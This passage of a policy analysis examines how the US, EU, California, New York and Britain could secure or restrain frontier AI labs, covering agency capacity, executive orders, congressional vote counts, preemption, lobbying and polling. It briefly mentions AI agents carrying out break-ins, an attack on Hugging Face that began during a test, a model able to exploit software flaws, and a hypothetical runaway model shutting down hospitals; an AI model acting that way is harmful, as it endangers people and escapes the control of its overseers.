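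If each review occupied ten people for a month, CAISI's whole staff could handle three at a time. Other researchers have estimated that an adequate CAISI would cost about $84 million to $100 million a year, which is tiny beside what the labs spend on computing. Hiring may be harder than finding the money, because people who can test a frontier model can earn far more by building one. Rasser would exempt the agency from normal federal pay scales, borrow specialists from the NSA and the national laboratories, and give it a secure computing centre for classified tests.

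CAISI also lacks power and independence. It can test a model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot block a release. The commerce secretary, who signed the June order, can dismiss its leaders at will. Shortly after the voluntary testing scheme began, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Some officials wanted the traditional national security agencies to handle AI security instead.

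The NSA is a better choice than CAISI for testing whether a lab could withstand an attack by a state. It has professional hackers with security clearances, secure buildings, and access to intelligence about foreign spies, all of which CAISI lacks. Outsiders can't judge the NSA's exact capacity because its staff numbers and budget are secret. It also has no general authority to order a private company to change a product or improve its security, so Congress would have to grant it that authority.

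The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It looks for software flaws to use against foreign targets, so it might want to keep a model's most dangerous abilities for itself. In 2017, the WannaCry attack crippled computers around the world through a Windows flaw that the NSA had exploited in secret until someone stole its tools. The agency is also used to working in secret, while the public needs to know why the government has blocked a product.

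CAISI would be better placed to make the decisions and publish the reasons, while NSA staff ran the classified tests. This would work only if CAISI's leaders were independent enough to disagree with the NSA and the commerce secretary.

### What other governments can already do

Several governments outside Washington have passed laws on frontier AI or built institutions to test it. The table compares their powers with the American export order.

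| Government | Can it secure a lab? | Can it block a model? | Can it slow development? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, by export order | Partly, by controlling foreign access to weights | It has done so, but the law is disputed | Barely | Once, for 18 days |
| European Union | It can require adequate security and fine companies | Yes, within the EU | Only indirectly | Powers date from August 2026 |
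| California | It can make labs describe their security | No | No | Labs publish safety documents |
| New York | Much like California | No | No | Law takes effect in January 2027 |
| Britain | No | No | No | Voluntary testing |

The European Union has the broadest powers on paper. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect both the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum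 fine would be $1.2 billion.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Under the code, each company states which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The code also calls for measures such as encrypting the weights, limiting who can reach them and having outsiders test the defences. This level of security is roughly RAND's SL3. The company must also plan for any other attackers it expects, which can include foreign intelligence services, but the code leaves much of the judgment about them to the company.

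Europe has trouble using these powers. The Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and it appointed its 60-member scientific panel only in June, according to Parekh's (2026) summary of New York Times reporting, *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test. In late September, commissioners were still asking what they could do, and whether tougher rules would merely hurt Europe if nobody else followed.

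The Commission also has limited influence over what happens in an American lab. It can threaten a company's European sales, a serious penalty, but a developer could keep a dangerous model in-house or release it everywhere except Europe. European officials have no right to enter a data centre in Virginia to check who can copy the weights.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally, which rules on model release usually miss.

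SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security, though, and California can't stop a lab from training or releasing a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. The law can still be useful because it prohibits labs from misdescribing their security and protects whistleblowers who report serious dangers. Legislators can use these reports to work out what a stricter law should require.

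New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, which has long experience examining banks, to oversee frontier developers. This office could matter more than the higher fines, since somebody has to read the companies' reports and notice what is missing.

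Britain has taken nearly the opposite approach to the EU. It has no law for frontier AI, but its AI Security Institute has, by Rasser's account, about ten times CAISI's funding, and it helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release. Labs cooperate voluntarily and could stop. Under a 2021 law, ministers can block the purchase of a British AI lab on national security grounds, but they have no comparable power to make the lab protect its weights from foreign spies.

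## Getting intervention past presidents, legislatures and lobbies

Congress would have to pass a law before CAISI could block a model or the NSA could order a lab to tighten its security. President Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. So far he has preferred to repeal AI rules or make them voluntary.

### What the White House has been willing to sign

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump repealed the AI order that President Biden had issued in 2023. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make companies share safety test results with the government before they released models above a certain capability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Because the requirement came from an executive order, the next president could end it without a vote in Congress.

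The administration then tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the letter.

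Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself, made some officials more cautious. They spent weeks drafting an order under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before public release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and some chief executives were already travelling to the ceremony when he called it off. He told reporters he didn't want anything to threaten the American lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

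David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, reportedly played a large part in the cancellation. Officials had briefed him on the draft, and he had indicated that he could accept it. But he began raising objections late the night before the ceremony, then phoned Trump in the morning without telling even his own staff, according to a Politico report cited in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

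According to the Washington Post's account, relayed in Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, Sacks argued that companies would feel compelled to seek clearance whatever the order said, that reviews could delay even minor updates, and that a later administration could turn the system into a weapon. Officials replied that the order covered only frontier models, and that a later president could write a new order anyway.

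Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump. Musk said afterwards that he didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had already decided when they talked, according to the Greek news site Enikos. The accounts of these calls come from unnamed sources. Trump had also opposed AI rules for more than a year, so he may not have needed much persuading.

He signed a revised version in private on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), keeps the government's access voluntary and cuts it to 30 days at most. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The cancelled draft had the same disclaimer.

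BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, found two notable differences between the versions: the shorter window and a role for the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument, since Trump signed practically the same document.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off Fable, which made Sacks's first warning look reasonable. But the department used export law, which would have been available even if Trump had signed nothing, so keeping the review scheme weak did not protect companies from sudden orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to the opposite risk, that a voluntary scheme will miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part or 30 days is too short.

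After break-ins by AI agents over the summer, Trump again chose a voluntary measure. On 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee make sure problems get fixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

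The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", places no legal duty on anyone. It contains no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies don't have to publish the results. A lab could hire a lenient auditor, show the report only to its own board and still comply. None of the four promises slows training or sets a standard for protecting model weights from spies.

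The accord could still help Congress, because a committee can ask each signatory who its auditor is and what the auditor found. A company with no answer will have broken a promise that one of its leaders signed in public. The accord also leaves room for legislation, since its text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

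### Counting votes in the new Congress

From January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A bill needs 218 votes in a full House, so they can pass one there with 41 to spare. In the Senate, opponents can block most bills by prolonging debate (a filibuster) unless 60 senators vote to end it. Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override a veto by Trump. The table assumes that all members are present and all Democrats vote in favour.

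| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Shortfall | Share of Republicans who must join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 18% |

A moderate bill could win the votes of four Republican senators. Wiblin counts Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among those who have led the push for action on AI. Winning eleven would be much harder, because a quarter of the party's senators would have to defy their president on a subject he cares about. Wiblin expects a bill that attracted eleven today would probably be too weak to be of much use.

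Most bills also have to get through committee before either chamber votes on them. A bill that gave the NSA a testing role, let the secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns and had NIST write standards would fall under several committees, and any of their chairs could delay or rewrite it. A select panel on AI could draft a single bill instead. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out such a panel. But Semafor reported in November that some Democrats due to lead committees oppose a panel because it would take issues away from them. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, hasn't taken a position on a joint committee, which his defeated rival, Chris Van Hollen, had backed.

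The chairs have a stake in the outcome, but their case is also reasonable. Their committees already have experienced staff and working relationships with the agencies, while a new panel would lose months hiring people. But if the chairs win, someone in the leadership will have to make them agree on one text. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members from both parties, can help write bills but can't send them to the floor.

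### Whose rules would survive a federal law

Preemption may be the hardest part of the text to agree on. A federal law can act as a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or as a floor, which lets them. New York will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. If Congress set the limit at 15 days, New York could keep its shorter deadline only if the federal law were a floor.

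In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to get it without offering federal rules in exchange. They put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that summer's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a House bill that would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze.

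The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing risk, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) listed five original cosponsors. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas, but would not affect state rules on subjects such as protecting minors. On 19 November, after her party's victory, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the change.

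Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, says companies need one standard to follow in all 50 states. As an example, he cited online safety laws, some of which require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it, Keith reported from a panel on 1 December. Fiefia replied at the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast noted that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based on its own economist's assumption that AI would be adopted faster.

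Schruers's argument is stronger for a small business that sells chatbots than for a frontier lab. The California and New York laws on frontier models apply to a handful of companies, impose similar requirements and don't conflict. A lab that reports every incident within the shortest deadline meets the deadlines in both.

Politically, though, a ceiling is the main concession Democrats can offer. It could win over the Republican senators they need, but they would lose some of their own members. A floor would keep Democrats together but give Republicans and the industry little reason to help. Congress could compromise by overriding state law only where the federal law imposes a real duty on the same subject, and only for as long as that duty lasts.

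The states may also change the bargaining. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If those states pass strict laws, the companies will value a national standard more and may accept tougher terms to get one.

### Working around a veto

Congress can attach AI provisions to a bill that the president needs. The usual choice is the annual defence bill, which few members want to oppose because it covers soldiers' pay. Members are already trying to add chip controls to it, and Wiblin would use such a bill to give CAISI proper funding. A president can still veto the defence bill, as Trump did in December 2020, but Congress overrode that veto by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

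Opponents of regulation can use the same method, as they tried to with the 2025 moratorium. Negotiators also tend to drop anything that might stop the whole bill from passing. That favours measures with broad support, such as requiring better protection for model weights, which Wiblin thinks 70 or more senators could support. A waiting period or a cap on compute would be much harder to pass this way.

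Democrats will also have powers that don't require Trump's signature. With 56 senators, they can reject his nominees for posts that deal with AI. They can call witnesses and demand documents in both chambers, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas his party would issue. Hearings can't make a lab slow down, but they could establish how many thefts it has detected and what it is training now, which officials would need to know before writing sensible rules.

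### The money and the companies behind it

Supporters of light regulation began raising election money early. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who later signed the White House accord. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both figures are opening sums rather than campaign totals.

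Ordinary lobbying is much cheaper. OpenAI reported to Congress that it spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Chip makers have joined in, and since the election Nvidia has been looking for lobbyists with ties to Democrats.

Companies also have influence because so much of the economy now depends on them. Trump said in May that the order could have been "a blocker" to an industry that brings investment and jobs. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a scandal involving a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Trump and Vance pressed the board to take him back, and it did. A president might fear a similar fall if a slowdown cut chip orders, though regulation didn't cause this one. Security rules carry less of that risk because a lab that guards its weights better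 still buys as many chips.

Trump also has reason to listen to voters who dislike AI. Musk, Sacks and the big AI companies are important donors who may help finance Republican campaigns, but many of Trump's supporters worry that AI will take their jobs and raise their electricity bills, according to the Washington Post report that Enikos relayed.

Labs that ask for rules have interests of their own. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that in 2023 OpenAI publicly called for regulation while lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI law. In the same article, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute pointed out that OpenAI only ever asked for rules on future or very powerful systems, which left out everything it was already selling. In September 2026, after the heads of three labs endorsed a slower pace, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government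 to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that none had named a model they would delay, though Anthropic has since delayed a training run.

It is more useful to watch whether a company supports or opposes a specific text. In May 2026, OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported the draft order with its 90-day window, while other companies pushed for 14 days. That counts in OpenAI's favour, though the scheme was voluntary and OpenAI could have left at any time. The FRONTIER Act will be a better test, because a lab that wants binding rules should be willing to support them even if stricter state laws survive.

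### What the polls asked

Advocates often cite a Gallup survey, published in September 2025, in which 80% of American adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall describe the survey as nationally representative.

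Gallup's result shows real support for rules, but that support is less specific than it sounds. The question combined AI safety with data security, which is popular by itself, and asked about maintaining rules, not adding strict new ones. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. Someone who wanted only to keep companies from leaking medical records could have agreed.

Wiblin also says that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He seems to have combined two results from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, carried out from 17 to 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% said "too quickly", 2% "too slowly" and 19% "at about the right pace", while 16% weren't sure. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The correction makes little difference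 to the claim about speed, but the public's low confidence is awkward for anyone who wants the government to act.

A September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago, had similar results. In it, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

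In a 2023 poll of 1,001 Americans reported by Vox, 72% already wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. This support had little effect, partly because people agreed on caution but not on who should impose it. *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, found that eight in ten favoured a careful approach, but 28% wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. AP-NORC found that few people thought either party was better at handling AI, so neither could expect to win many votes with the issue.

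Support for limits can also shrink when a question mentions a drawback. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, 19% of voters initially wanted policies for developing AI as fast as possible. That share rose to 33% after they considered China becoming the world leader, although 50% still preferred limits.

Legislators care most about how many people will vote on the issue. In a district of 300,000 voters that split as Gallup's sample did, 240,000 would want rules and 27,000 would want speed. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second chose their candidate on this issue alone, supporting rules would win 2,400 votes and supporting speed would win 2,700. A representative could therefore gain votes by siding with the 9% who want speed, even before counting donations.

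The November elections suggest that AI now matters more to voters. More than half of respondents in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Wiblin gives AI less weight, ranking it perhaps fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash against Republicans. The poll's wording also combines concerns about AI with concerns about data centres. A voter who is angry about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill doesn't necessarily want Congress to guard model weights or delay a training run.

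### Too slow or unwilling

The US executive branch can act quickly on AI. It took Fable off the market three days after release, and Trump reversed weeks of work on the May order in one morning. This suggests that slow institutions are not the main reason the US lacks binding rules. Another explanation is that the people in charge don't want to act.

Trump's choices fit the second explanation better. The Utah bill wouldn't have delayed any product, but the White House still called it unfixable. The White House may have objected partly because the bill came from a state, since it was about to ask Congress for a national standard. But the national measures it adopted, the June order and the September accord, were voluntary. Trump doesn't oppose all intervention, as his treatment of Anthropic shows, but he has opposed general rules that would bind companies in advance and limit his own discretion.

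Congress's failure to pass a law on frontier models owes more to its slowness than to Trump's opposition. Biden was willing to regulate, but Congress sent him no such law either, and the executive order he used instead lasted less than 15 months. The next two years should help show which cause matters more. If a bill gets 60 votes in the Senate and Trump vetoes it, his opposition will be the obstacle. If the bill never leaves committee because the chairs can't agree, a more willing president wouldn't have been enough.

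### Whether the hurdles do some good

Such laws should arguably be hard to pass, because lawmakers understand frontier AI poorly and the technology changes every few months. A bill that only a bare majority supports today may look foolish in a year. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and, before any court had ruled on it, replaced it in May 2026 with a milder one based mainly on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. Supporters of the new version can see it as correcting a hasty law, while critics can see it as giving in to pressure, since xAI and the Justice Department had both sued.

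The hurdles that slow intervention also stop hasty deregulation. The budget bill could have banned most state AI laws for ten years without any federal rules to replace them, but the need to win over senators gave opponents time to organise.

But the same hurdles also protect bad laws, because repealing a law takes as many votes as enacting it. They also don't constrain decisions the executive makes alone, such as the June export order. And they make inaction the default, which is safe only if the danger grows slowly. Congress could address most of the concern about haste by writing laws that expire after two or three years unless it renews them. A bad law would then lapse without a supermajority having to repeal it.

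### Whether a shock would change votes

Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses it will take something at least as shocking to move Trump or assemble a majority that can override him.

The evidence from 2026 is thin. Two representatives introduced the kill switch bill two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, which suggests the attack prompted them. The FRONTIER Act appeared the same day, but its sponsors had been circulating a draft since June. Introducing a bill also carries much less political risk for a member than voting against a president or a donor.

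Public opinion hardly seems to have moved. Pew's figure was 63% five months before the attack, and AP-NORC's was 64% two months after it. The two polls aren't strictly comparable because Pew let people say they weren't sure. Excluding those people would raise Pew's figure to about 75%, so the comparison gives no sign of a jump. If the attack had an effect, it probably made people who were already worried care more.

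An older case, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, shows that Congress can regulate quickly after a scandal and later loosen the rules. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of false accounts, and a Senate committee approved a bill on corporate fraud the following June. A week later, the telephone company WorldCom admitted to an even larger fraud. Within about a month, the Senate passed the final act 99 to 0 and the House passed it 423 to 3. Small companies later complained about the cost of the audits it required, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted many of them from one requirement.

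In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported extending background checks to more gun sales. In April 2013, a proposal to do this got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Supporters had a proposal ready and broad public support, but they faced organised opponents who would vote on that issue alone.

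AI companies don't have millions of committed voters, so a disaster might move Congress more easily than Sandy Hook did. But they have far more money, and they can argue that slowing down would hand the lead to China, an argument that has already worked on Trump. A lot would depend on the kind of disaster. A runaway model that shut down hospitals would be impossible to ignore, but a foreign spy who copied a lab's weights would try to hide the theft, so it might produce no shock at all. Legislators who want to secure the labs therefore have less to gain from waiting for a disaster than those who want to slow them down, and they already have more votes.
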